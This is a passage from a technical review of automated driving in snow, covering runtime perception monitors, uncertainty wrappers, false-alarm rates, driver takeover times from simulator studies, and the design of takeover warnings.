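More recent results from everyday driving are much weaker. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, collected recordings from 173 drivers using supervised driving systems and tested whether models could predict that the driver was about to take over. When limited to one false alarm per hour of driving, the best model caught 28% of takeovers, typically three seconds ahead, which was the longest lead the test allowed. This model could use the driver's pedal and steering inputs, so it was mostly recognising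 takeovers that had already begun. Without those inputs, the models caught at most 2%.

Drivers had started 92.5% of these takeovers themselves, perhaps often for reasons unrelated to perception, so the experiment is weak evidence about detecting snow. It does show how much worse a predictor can look when researchers count its false alarms per hour instead of testing it on a balanced test set.

#### Disagreement between sensors

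A monitor can also compare two independent estimates of the same thing. If the radar places a car 40 m ahead and the camera places it at 60 m, at least one of them is wrong. Kuhn describes an experiment in which Fridman and colleagues ran a second steering network alongside Tesla's Autopilot. They used disagreements between the two to predict disengagements five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy.

Disagreement between sensors does not show which estimate to trust. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes a test collision in which a police car cut in from the next lane. The radar had measured the police car's position accurately, but the software considered only vehicles already in the test car's lane and used a camera estimate that placed the police car too far away. By the time the software switched to the radar reading, it was too late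 to brake. The collision would not have happened if the software had used the radar reading from the start.

Kuhn predicted how reliable each sensor currently was and gave less weight to the less reliable ones. This improved a standard object detector by 4.6%. Comparing the sensors or weighting them by reliability doesn't help when slush covers both.

#### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is software placed around a recognition network to estimate how likely the network's current output is to be wrong. Kläs and Sembach set out the concept and its mathematics, and attribute errors to three sources: weaknesses in the network, poor input data, and use outside the conditions the network was built for.

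*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes a wrapper that estimates a neural network's error rate in the current conditions without access to the network's internal signals. A decision tree sorts images by questions such as whether it is raining and how dirty the lens is, so that images on the same branch were taken in similar conditions. Engineers run the network on a separate set of labelled images and count its errors on each branch. During a drive, the wrapper finds the branch that matches the current conditions and reports that branch's error rate, adjusted for the limited number of test images.

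Suppose the heavy-snow branch contains 1,000 test images and the network gets 50 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, and engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 6.3%. With only 100 images and 5 errors, that upper bound would be about 10%. For the same observed error rate, the wrapper therefore uses a higher bound in conditions that engineers have tested less.

Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, show how this differs from an ordinary confidence score, using a network that recognises speed-limit signs. The network's confidence is 99.99%. From the GPS position, the camera image and a rain sensor, the wrapper puts the probability of error below 0.2% in one situation and below 1.7% in another. In a third, the wrapper's upper limit on that probability is 100%, presumably because the car is outside the network's intended region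 of use.

Wrappers suit known perception limits well, because they turn a measured condition directly into a risk. But they cover only the conditions in their test data. Groß and colleagues added nine defects to their images, including rain, haze, darkness and dirt on the lens, but not snow. A wrapper for winter driving would need tests in snow and a reliable way to detect it. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) mentions a rain sensor or a network trained to recognise rain as possible inputs, and both can be wrong.

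Combining several images can also easily make the estimated error probability too low. If the error probability is 10% for each of ten images of the same sign, multiplying the ten figures gives one in ten billion. That would be correct only if the errors were independent, but the same snow on the lens affects all ten images. Using the highest of the ten figures gives 10%, which is safer but ignores any information the other images add. Groß and colleagues instead give the wrapper facts about the whole sequence, such as how many of the ten results agree.

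Hecker and colleagues noted that it was often hard to tell why their learned monitor rated a scene as hazardous. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) addresses this with a monitor that learns readable rules about the conditions in which a detector works reliably. Engineers can use the same rules to define the operational design domain (ODD) and to check during a drive whether the car is still within it.

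### Information from outside the car

Weather services, road operators and other cars can report snow far beyond the range of a car's sensors. At 130 km/h, a report of snow 5 km ahead gives more than two minutes' notice.

TM4CAD, a project funded by CEDR, the organisation of European road authorities, developed a framework for sharing reports of current conditions, called "distributed ODD attribute value awareness". An attribute is one of the conditions that define a car's operational design domain (ODD), such as road friction, and its value is the current measurement. The road operator supplies the values and each car compares them with its own limits, so the operator doesn't need to know the limits of every car model.

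TM4CAD (2023) lists attributes of the operational design domain (ODD), including surface friction, cold pavement that could freeze if wet, and two grades of snow or slush on the road. Slides from CEDR (2022) give black ice as an example hazard and state that equipment outside the car can measure any ODD attribute. *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness* (Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues, 2023) covers how to put the framework into practice, and another project report studies what manufacturers, traffic managers and maintenance crews need to know when a car approaches bad weather.

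The NDS Association, an industry group for digital map standards, promotes a more centralised design, in which an outside system compares the conditions with the ODD and tells the car whether it may drive itself on a given stretch of road. This simplifies the car's software and lets the outside system use reports from a whole fleet. However, an error in the central system could affect many cars at once.

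Outside reports can be out of date or too coarse. A snow shower moving at 30 km/h is 5 km from its reported position after ten minutes. A shower 2 km wide can also pass between two weather stations without reaching either, and a car at 130 km/h crosses it in less than a minute. TM4CAD therefore includes quality criteria for the information, including some for timing. Weather stations also can't detect slush on a car's radar, so outside reports can supplement the car's own checks but not replace them.

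### Thresholds, margins and hysteresis

Most of these monitors produce a number, such as a detection range or an error probability. Engineers have to choose the value at which the car asks the driver to take over. For a range check, the threshold can be calculated as

*R* = *s* + *r* · (*T* + *τ*) + *e*

Here *s* is the stopping distance, *r* is how fast the range is shrinking, *T* is the time the driver gets before the car brakes, *τ* is the monitor's delay and *e* is the largest likely error in the range estimate. In the earlier slippery-road example, where the range shrank by 1 m every second, the threshold was 74 m. If the monitor takes three seconds to react and can overestimate the range by 10 m, the threshold rises to 87 m.

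Part of the delay is deliberate. Kuhn's monitor made ten predictions a second, and brief disturbances such as bumps in the road could distort some of them. Kuhn therefore averaged the predictions over about three seconds, and the monitor raised an alarm only if the average was above 50%. Averaging over a shorter period gives faster alarms but more false ones.

A single threshold works poorly when conditions fluctuate around it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain* points out that a system near the boundary of its ODD may move in and out of it many times without detecting the changes. A system that detected and acted on every change could pass control back and forth. Suppose the estimated range in light snow goes from 95 m to 86 m, 89 m, 84 m and 92 m over two minutes. With one threshold at 87 m, the car would twice request a takeover and then offer to drive again.

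Engineers prevent repeated handovers with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for leaving and resuming automation. The car might request a takeover at 87 m but offer to drive again only after the range has stayed above 110 m for a full minute. If the range fluctuated around 87 m, the driver would take over once and keep driving. Hysteresis also helps with decision trees, which can assign very different error probabilities to two almost identical amounts of rain. However, the driver sometimes has to drive in conditions that the system could handle.

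### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that is nearly always right can still produce mostly false alarms, because a car rarely reaches its known limits in ordinary driving. Suppose a monitor checks the car's perception once a minute for 50,000 checks, or about 833 hours of driving, and perception is degraded in 100 of those checks. If the monitor detects 95% of the degraded cases and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of the others, it raises 95 correct alarms and 499 false ones.

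The monitor then gives 95 true alarms and 499 false ones, so about 16% of its alarms are true. The driver gets a false alarm roughly every 100 minutes. The table shows how the result changes with the monitor and the weather.

| Case | Degraded checks | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false positives | 100 | 95 | 499 | 16% |
| 95% detection, 0.1% false positives | 100 | 95 | 50 | 66% |
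| 95% detection, 1% false positives, in winter storms | 5,000 | 4,750 | 450 | 91% |
| 86% detection, 15% false positives | 100 | 86 | 7,485 | 1% |

The last row uses roughly the rates that Kuhn measured for predictions seven seconds ahead. Kuhn did not test one-minute checks, so the row is only an illustration, but it shows why good results on a balanced test set don't carry over to ordinary roads. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), a journal article by Kuhn and colleagues, reports a false-positive rate of 20% for a related version, which would make the problem worse.

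Subramanian and Büker describe a simulated test of a monitor that checked whether laser data contained enough distinctive features for a vehicle to work out its position. The monitor was always right when it classified the vehicle as within its operational design domain (ODD), but it was right only 23.54% of the time when it classified the vehicle as outside.

The winter-storm row suggests a remedy, which is to use the weather to decide how seriously to take other warnings. A slight drop in image quality is probably harmless on a warm, dry day. At −1 °C, with a road operator reporting snow ahead, the same drop is much more likely to indicate a real limit. Engineers can therefore set a lower alarm threshold in winter weather and a higher one otherwise. However, the higher threshold makes the monitor slower to react to problems unrelated to weather, such as a cracked lens on a sunny day.

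They also have to weigh false alarms against misses, which are worse in an eyes-off car than in a supervised one. In the first row, the monitor misses five of the 100 degraded cases. A more sensitive threshold might catch three of those five but add hundreds of false alarms. Each false alarm interrupts drivers and may make them trust the next request less.

### Monitors that share the camera's weakness

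A monitor may be least reliable when the car needs it. If snow and low sun hide a pedestrian from the camera, the pedestrian is also hidden from a monitor that analyses the same image. TRIM has this problem with lidar. When a dark coat returns no echoes, the detector's internal signals may look much as they would on an empty road. The same concern applies to Tesla's software for detecting degraded camera visibility, which US regulators are investigating.

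Detecting a bad image can be easier than recognising what it hides. A person looking at a photograph taken through a dirty window can tell that the window is dirty without knowing what is behind the dirt. Hecker and colleagues found that predicting their driving model's failures was easier than predicting the correct driving decisions. Kuhn's review includes a network by Jatzkowski and colleagues that recognised overexposed camera images with 97% accuracy. Another, by Amini and colleagues, flagged every test image from a malfunctioning camera and 97% of images taken at times of day missing from its training data.

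This reply works well for problems that affect much of the image, such as glare, fog or a covered lens, but less well for small or local ones. A clump of slush may cover only the part of the image that contains the pedestrian, and a thin sheet of black ice may look like a wet road even to a clean camera. Kuhn points out another difficulty for monitors that check for unfamiliar images. The differences between road scenes can be subtle, whereas many tests of these monitors use images that look nothing like the training data.

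Engineers can also give the monitor evidence from sources other than the camera. Subramanian and Büker define operational design domain (ODD) monitoring as using functions that still work to detect one that doesn't. Low sun can impair a camera but is unlikely to affect a thermometer, a radar or a road operator's report. Yatbaz and colleagues note, however, that extra sensors used only for monitoring are not always worth their cost in production cars. An extra sensor may also add little if the same conditions impair both it and the camera, as when a rain sensor sits behind the same snow-covered windscreen.

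Finally, the car can require positive evidence that its sensors are working. It would continue only if it had recently detected a vehicle, sign or lane marking at the necessary distance, rather than driving on until the monitor found a fault. A camera with no useful view would fail this check even if the monitor could not identify the fault. A working camera might also fail it on an empty, snow-covered road, so the car would hand over control more often than necessary. Detecting a distant lorry would also not prove that the camera could detect a pedestrian in dark clothes at the same distance.

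## How much time a driver needs to take over

The third premise is that a driver can resume control properly in the time left. Someone watching a film has to notice the request, look up, put down anything they are holding and get their hands and feet to the controls. They also have to work out what is happening on the road, decide what to do and do it. They then need a while to settle into driving. The steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking for the nearest lorry.

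The first steps of a takeover are quick. In a simulator experiment by Gold and Bengler, drivers looked at the road 0.7 to 0.9 seconds after the request and touched the steering wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. But a hand on the wheel doesn't show that the driver has understood the scene. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and measured takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate action. Researchers usually define this as the moment when the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10%. Reaching for the controls takes about the same time across situations, perhaps because it is close to a reflex, but the time to a deliberate action varies much more.

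Drivers take even longer to drive well again. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and Lai (2014) switched off the automation in a simulator, either at regular intervals or after drivers had looked away from the road for a certain time. The drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to drive steadily, according to *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025), a Virginia Tech review of eyes-off systems. At 130 km/h, a car covers 1.4 km in 40 seconds. The automation gave no takeover request before it switched off, so a good request would probably shorten these delays. The review also cites a study in which people who had been busy with another task drove less steadily for up to five minutes afterwards.

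### What the experiments measured

Much of the later research follows an early experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013). They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator on a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h, told them that the automation was flawless, and gave them a visually demanding task on a screen. When the takeover request sounded, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed a crash in the lane. The crash was five seconds away for half the drivers and seven seconds away for the other half. Another group drove the same road by hand, without any warning.

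When drivers had five seconds to take over, those who braked did so after 2.06 seconds on average, and those who steered did so after 2.27 seconds. With seven seconds, the averages rose to 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. The drivers spent part of the extra time deciding and part on the manoeuvre. In both groups, only a few looked over their shoulder before changing lane, so a car in the blind spot could have led to a second crash.

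Drivers who took over also braked and swerved harder than people who had been driving all along. Gold and colleagues recorded each driver's strongest acceleration in any direction. For drivers taking over, it averaged 6.8 m/s² with five seconds' warning and 5.7 m/s² with seven, a difference small enough to be chance. For those already driving, it averaged 2.9 and 1.8 m/s². Two extra seconds therefore did not make up for having been away from the task, although the comparison group had only 13 drivers with usable data. The slippery road in the earlier example allowed 2.5 m/s², so a typical manoeuvre by either takeover group would have ended in a skid there.

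A handover for snow should be easier in one respect than the one in Gold's experiment, because no crashed cars block the lane. If the request comes early enough, the driver only has to stay in lane and slow down. The experiment is a better model of a request that comes too late.

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency takeovers by 26 drivers in a simulator, who could resume control whenever they felt it was safe. The median takeover time was 4.56 seconds for drivers who had only been monitoring the system and 6.06 seconds for drivers who had been reading. The slowest takeover took 25.75 seconds, by a driver who had not been reading. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues found that these medians were 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than those from experiments with time pressure.

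The largest collection of results is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments reported 520 average takeover times under different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown.

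When an experiment compared a short time budget with a long one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over with the long one. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the difference between how fast people can take over and how fast they want to. Someone with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat first. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of danger, since people are quickest when they have to swerve or brake at once.

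#### How long a budget is enough

Hua and colleagues conclude that no single amount of time suits every takeover. They consider five to seven seconds sufficient in light traffic at low speed. Ten seconds, also the minimum under the UN rules, usually leaves a comfortable margin if the driver's other task was undemanding. After an absorbing task or in complicated traffic, drivers may need 12 to 15 seconds or more. The experiments behind these figures partly disagree. Heinrich and colleagues found ten seconds adequate for avoiding a simple road blockage, while Kuehn and colleagues argued that it may be too short for people reading or using a tablet.

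Liang and colleagues treat the time budget as a sum:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the part of the time budget left for the manoeuvre after the driver's first deliberate action. Researchers had recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. A comparison of these budgets with the takeover times in the same experiments found an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, so most of the recommended time was for the manoeuvre.

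The six seconds partly reflect how researchers designed their experiments. Of the eleven studies that Liang and colleagues list, eight recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tested. If a study compares four seconds with seven and drivers do better with seven, it cannot show whether ten would have been better. In one of the studies with a wider range, Wu and colleagues tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds at 60 km/h. Average takeover times stayed at about three seconds for the three longer budgets, yet they recommended 15.

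Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 measures, from lane position to heart rate, and no generally accepted standard. One common measure is how close, in seconds, the car came to a collision. A driver can score well by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and endangers the traffic behind.

### What slows drivers down

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which isolates the effect of each condition better than comparing results from different laboratories.

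| Condition | Compared with | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device | Not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed | Alert, with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | No traffic | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | No other task | +0.29 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate | Unexpected request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover | First takeover | −1.00 s |

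The figures for closed eyes, traffic and anticipation each rest on five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is much better supported, and it appeared in all three statistical methods Zhang and colleagues used. Moving the arms from a phone or tablet to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. This favours a film on the car's own screen over one on a phone. The car can also stop the film itself, and the driver doesn't have to find somewhere to put a phone.

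Drivers take longer to take over in dense traffic because they have to look around before they act. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, cited by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Drivers may respond sooner if they anticipate the request. Some participants could guess from the weather or the traffic that one was coming, as a driver might after glancing up and seeing dark clouds. Staged warnings are meant to produce the same effect.

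Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on takeover time in six experiments, including one that compared 20-year-olds with 70-year-olds, even though older people usually react more slowly. Older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to, or by getting less absorbed in other tasks. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, however, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average and younger ones 3.61. Few experiments have included anyone over 80.

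There is less evidence on fatigue. Zhang and colleagues had to leave out drowsiness because most of the papers didn't record it. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness from fatigue, which can follow from long, monotonous monitoring even if the person isn't sleepy. Both conditions make it harder for drivers to work out what is happening on the road. Some drivers will fall asleep. Hua and colleagues cite a study that found a 3.38% rate of sleeping during eyes-off driving.

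### Why averages mislead

Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but some take several times as long. The time budget has to be long enough for these slower drivers, and the average takeover time is a poor guide to how long they need.

The older readers in Li's experiment took an average of 4.33 seconds to make their first deliberate action, with a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about 1 in 1,000 would need more than ten seconds. Under a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail and usually suits response times better, about 12 in 1,000 would need more than ten seconds and about 8 in 100 more than seven. To cover 999 drivers in 1,000 under this distribution, the car would have to allow 14 seconds for the first deliberate action, and more for the manoeuvre. These figures are only illustrative, because the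 experiment did not measure such rare cases.

Few experiments could measure how long the slowest drivers take. Many have about 20 participants, and a sample that size has only an 18% chance of including someone from the slowest 1 in 100. Even the slowest participants in a laboratory are awake, sober and in the driver's seat. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from far rarer cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and they say that their analysis cannot show what time budget is safe.

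Across the experiments, conditions with longer average takeover times also tended to have a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82. Holding a phone adds 1.33 seconds to the average, so it probably adds more than that for the slowest drivers.

### Out of the loop

A person driving by hand keeps track of the surroundings almost without trying, including the van two cars ahead, the motorcycle in the mirror and the grip of the tyres. Psychologists call this situation awareness. Drivers who stop following what the car and the traffic are doing are "out of the loop", and after a takeover request they have to rebuild that awareness from scratch. This probably explains much of the gap in Gold's experiment, where people driving by hand, even without a warning sound, responded about twice as fast as those taking over from the automation.

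The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. The operator gets little practice but has to step in when something unusual happens, which takes more skill than routine work. The operator also needs time to find out what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge added that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely intervene.

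Handing over in snow fits this description closely. The car does the easy driving on dry roads and hands control back to the driver when the road is slippery and the view is poor. A driver who relies on the automation all winter may have had little recent practice even on dry roads. Hua and colleagues therefore recommend regular periods of manual driving. The laboratory studies hardly measure this loss of skill, because participants usually use the automation for less than an hour and then go back to driving manually.

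Supervised systems rely on the driver to keep watching, but people are poor at watching a process that almost never goes wrong. Even so, supervising drivers respond somewhat faster than drivers who are allowed to look away from the road. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all their data, and for one set of conditions it predicted a takeover time of 1.62 seconds with a supervised system and 2.15 seconds with a more automated one.

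The evidence on whether eyes-off cars should ban films and games is mixed. One experiment reported by Hua and colleagues supports some restrictions. Drivers who had listened to a novel knew more about the traffic around them than those who had watched TikTok, and those who had played games knew least. But a driver with nothing to do may get drowsy, and some studies suggest that a moderately engaging task keeps people alert and can improve the takeover. A ban could therefore replace distracted drivers with sleepy ones, who are harder to bring back to driving. Audiobooks look like a better compromise than games or silence, though one experiment is weak evidence.

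### What simulators leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only five of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues analysed used a real car. Researchers use simulators because they can't surprise a distracted driver with a crash on a public motorway. But nobody gets hurt in a simulator, which may make participants slower to respond or more willing to trust the automation. Participants also know that they are in an experiment about automated driving, and most experiments repeat the takeover, which makes people faster. In Gold's experiment, the request came after about 14 minutes on average, whereas a driver on the road might make dozens of uneventful trips before getting one.

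*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared takeover times in the simulator with those on real roads. Twelve drivers used Autopilot, Tesla's supervised system, on two English motorways at up to 70 mph, with a safety driver beside them. A screen and a recorded voice prompted them to resume control about a dozen times. The median takeover time was 3.08 seconds on the road and 4.56 seconds in the simulator, and the longest times were 15.41 and 25.75 seconds, respectively.

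The difference does not necessarily mean that people take over faster on real roads. Drivers in the simulator had to press a button on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard, while those in the Tesla could brake, steer or push a stalk beside the wheel. The road drivers had also taken extra training for insurance purposes and had to supervise the car throughout, and requests to switch modes came every 30 to 45 seconds. A driver who had been watching a film for an hour would have none of these advantages.

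Eriksson and colleagues sorted takeover times from the road and from the simulator, each from fastest to slowest, and found that the two lists were strongly correlated. They took this as evidence that simulators are a valid way to compare conditions, but almost any two sorted lists of response times will correlate strongly. The result shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, including the long tail, but not that a driver who is slow in a simulator is also slow on the road.

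Manufacturers' test drives provide far more data from real roads. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four companies, and calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds. But these were test drivers whose job was to watch the road and intervene, so the figure is almost no guide to how quickly a customer using an eyes-off system would take over. Data on customers' takeovers would be better evidence, but Hua and colleagues write that little is known about the real-world safety of eyes-off systems. They found no crash involving one in US federal data up to June 2025. That is weak evidence of safety, because so few of these cars are on the road and most are limited to traffic jams in good weather.

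### How far ahead the car has to ask

Engineers have to convert these times into distances. Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h can detect a bank of dense snow 250 m ahead. The car covers 361 m in ten seconds, so the driver would have only 6.9 seconds before reaching the snow. That is about the longer of the two warning times in Gold's study. Drivers given that much time did take over, but they swerved hard and seldom checked the blind spot.

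Information from outside the car gives the driver the most time to take over. At 130 km/h, a report of snow 2 km ahead gives 55 seconds of warning. The driver could take 10 seconds to resume control and another 40 to settle into driving, with about 5 seconds left before the snow. If the report is off by 1 km, the driver has either 28 or 83 seconds.

A lower speed also helps. The same 250 m gives ten seconds at 90 km/h and 15 seconds at 60 km/h. If the car must also be able to stop before the snow when nobody responds, the speed *v* has to satisfy

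10*v* + *v*² / (2*a*) ≤ 250

With the UN braking target of 4 m/s² for *a*, the highest speed is 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, at which the car travels 200 m while waiting and 50 m while braking. The car would have to drive at that speed whenever undetected snow might lie ahead, which on a cold day could mean the whole trip. It could instead start slowing down when it detects the snow. Braking gently at 2 m/s² from 130 km/h increases the time before the car reaches the snow from 6.9 to 9.3 seconds, and the car enters the snow at 63 km/h. However, drivers behind may not expect a car to slow down so much on a clear road.

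The third way is to set the limit early enough that the system can still drive in the first part of the snow. At a steady 130 km/h, with ten seconds for the driver to take over, the car would travel 111 m into the snow before the driver had to be in control. If nobody responded and the car braked at 4 m/s², it would need another 163 m and stop 274 m into the snow. A manufacturer can promise this only if its tests show that the system still works in snow of that density and that the road surface allows such braking.

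In the earlier example of slowly thickening snow, giving the driver 15 seconds instead of ten would raise the threshold for a request only from 87 m to 92 m. In a squall that cuts the range by 5 m every second, the same five extra seconds would raise it by 25 m. A car could therefore give the driver extra time in ordinary snowfall, and would need outside warnings or a lower speed mainly for sudden squalls.

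Liang and colleagues propose also adapting the time budget to the driver. The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic and from where the driver's eyes and hands are, then add a buffer. It would request a takeover sooner if the driver were holding a phone. The car has to make this prediction before the request, because once it is close to the snow, it can gain time only by slowing down.

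Liang and colleagues expect takeovers to improve as the time budget grows and then to get slightly worse, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Snow makes this mistake more likely because a driver who looks up 2 km before the shower sees a dry road and clear air, and cannot confirm the car's warning.

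## How the warning is given and what drivers understand of the limits

A driver warned 2 km before a snow shower has only the car's message to rely on. Even with plenty of time, the handover fails if the driver ignores the message, misunderstands it or presses the wrong pedal. The argument's fourth premise is that the warning produces the right response, which depends on how the car gives the warning and on what the driver already knows about the system's limits.

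A car can give three kinds of message about a limit, and each calls for a different response.

| Message | When it appears | What the driver should do | Example in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty display | Throughout the drive | Judge how far to rely on the system | A row of seven bars drops to three |
| Early notice | Before a limit that the car may reach | Look up and get ready, while the system keeps driving | "Snow reported in 4 km" |
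| Takeover request | When the system needs the driver | Take over | An alarm, red lights and "Snow ahead, take over" |

### Sound, light, vibration and speech

A driver watching a film can easily miss a light on the dashboard, but a sound or a vibration works wherever the driver is looking. In the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers took over sooner after a sound or a vibration than after a purely visual request. In *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis on vibration signals in cars, Pandey (2021) cites an experiment in which sound, light and vibration together worked best and light alone worked worst. Drivers also find combined signals more urgent and more annoying, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep the full combination for the takeover request and use a single, quieter signal for early notices.

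Speech can give a reason, but it takes a few seconds to hear. In experiments that compared beeps with beeps plus speech, drivers preferred the version with speech but reacted no faster. Pictures can help drivers decide how to respond. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues projected arrows or a coloured "carpet" onto the simulated road to show drivers whether to brake or change lane. The projections did not speed up the first reaction, but more drivers chose the right manoeuvre. Vibration can direct attention. Pandey describes a study by Telpaz and colleagues in which seat vibrations indicated vehicles approaching from behind, and drivers then checked their mirrors more systematically after a takeover request. This could reduce the missed blind-spot checks seen in Gold's experiment.

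Many systems escalate their warnings, starting with a mild signal and strengthening it if the driver does not respond. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes how BMW's eyes-off system, Personal Pilot, does this. An HMI, or human-machine interface, is the displays, signals and controls through which a driver and a car interact. The car gives an advance warning with a countdown, then a warning, then an acute warning, and finally makes an emergency stop. Escalation spares attentive drivers the loudest alarm. However, the car can skip the advance warning if there is too little time, so a driver who has learned to expect a countdown may not get one in a sudden squall.

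The best signal also depends on what the driver is doing. In *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA*, Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues (2022) matched early notices to the driver's activity in a simulator. Drivers playing a phone game received a text message, those watching a film felt the seat vibrate, those reading a book heard a voice, and those in conversation saw a message projected on the windscreen. The notice meant only "please pay attention". It came about 40 seconds before a takeover request, which came five seconds before an obstacle such as a fallen tree. In another session, the same drivers heard a spoken notice whatever they were doing.

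The 19 drivers took over faster and stayed closer to the centre of the lane when the notice matched their activity. Across both sessions, only 4 of 456 genuine takeovers failed. Five drivers disliked the vibrating seat because they couldn't tell from it where to look, and some wanted to know why the car had warned them. Both sessions included early notices, so the experiment shows the benefit of matching the signal to the driver's activity but not the benefit of warning early.

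### Giving the reason

A warning that names the hazard, such as "Snow ahead, take over", gives the driver something to look for. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, young drivers were more likely to avoid a crash after hearing "crosswalk ahead" than after "take over control". "Crosswalk ahead" also worked better than a longer message that added an instruction to scan for pedestrians.

A request to take over that includes its reason may also teach drivers the system's limits. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, tested this with 45 drivers aged 22 to 28 in a simulator. The simulated system drove at 80 km/h and could not handle curves with a radius below 230 m or fog that cut visibility below 40 m. All the drivers read about these limits in a manual beforehand.

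Each driver then went through 13 situations that combined sharp or gentle curves with thick, thin or no fog. The system requested a takeover in eight of them, ten seconds before it reached a limit. One group of 15 heard only "Take over!" A second group also heard the cause, such as "Thick fog, take over!" A third group heard the cause and, after switching the automation back on, an explanation that included the exact limit. For fog, this group heard that the system has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when visibility is below 40 m.

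In the fourteenth situation, the car approached a sharp curve and the takeover request failed, so the system switched off without warning. The car would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later unless the driver took over. Afterwards, the drivers took a test on which of the 13 earlier situations the system could handle.

| Message during the learning drives | Median test score (out of 13) | Took over before the system switched off | Crashed |
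|---|---|---|---|
| "Take over!" | 9 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| With the cause | 12 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| With the cause and a later explanation | 13 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Hearing the cause helped drivers on the test but hardly changed what they did when the request failed. Most of the difference seems to have come from the later explanation, which did not measurably increase the drivers' workload. Each group had only 15 drivers, so the comparison is rough, and the difference in takeover timing between the two groups that heard the cause could be due to chance. All three groups had read the same manual, so the results also suggest that a manual is not enough.

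This experiment matters for snow because a runtime monitor can miss a limit, which leaves an informed driver as the only safeguard. But the drivers in the simulator had no film or phone to distract them, and a road sign stated the radius of each curve, so anyone who remembered the 230 m limit could apply it. No road sign gives the system's reliable detection range in snow. A driver may know that the system stops working when this range falls below 80 m and still be unable to tell whether it is now 70 m or 100 m. It would probably be more useful to explain the limit by what the driver can see, such as lane markings disappearing under the snow.

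The stated reason also has to be the right one. If the car has left a snow shower with slush on its radar, the message "snow" would confuse a driver who sees a clear road, while "front sensor covered" would explain the request. Manufacturers may prefer to mention the weather, because Luo and colleagues found that trust fell more after internal problems, such as a sensor error, than after external ones, such as a roadblock. But the driver needs to know whether the road is dangerous or only the sensor is dirty, because snow on the road calls for slower driving.

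### Showing how well the system is coping

An uncertainty display shows drivers how well the system is working before they need to take over. In 2013, Helldin and colleagues tested one with 59 Swedish drivers while a simulated car drove itself through snow. One group saw seven bars in the instrument cluster that showed how well the car could currently drive itself, and a control group did not. The drivers with the bars took over faster when needed, although they had spent less time looking at the road. They also trusted the system less, which Helldin and colleagues interpreted as a more accurate view of what it could do in snow.

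*Automation Transparency*, a later simulator study by Kunze and colleagues, also found that drivers took over more safely when they could see the system's uncertainty. These drivers looked at the road more when uncertainty was high, but the display increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. Kunze (2017) had already pointed out that drivers have to keep glancing at the instrument cluster to notice a change in such displays. A driver absorbed in a film may not notice the bars falling from six to three.

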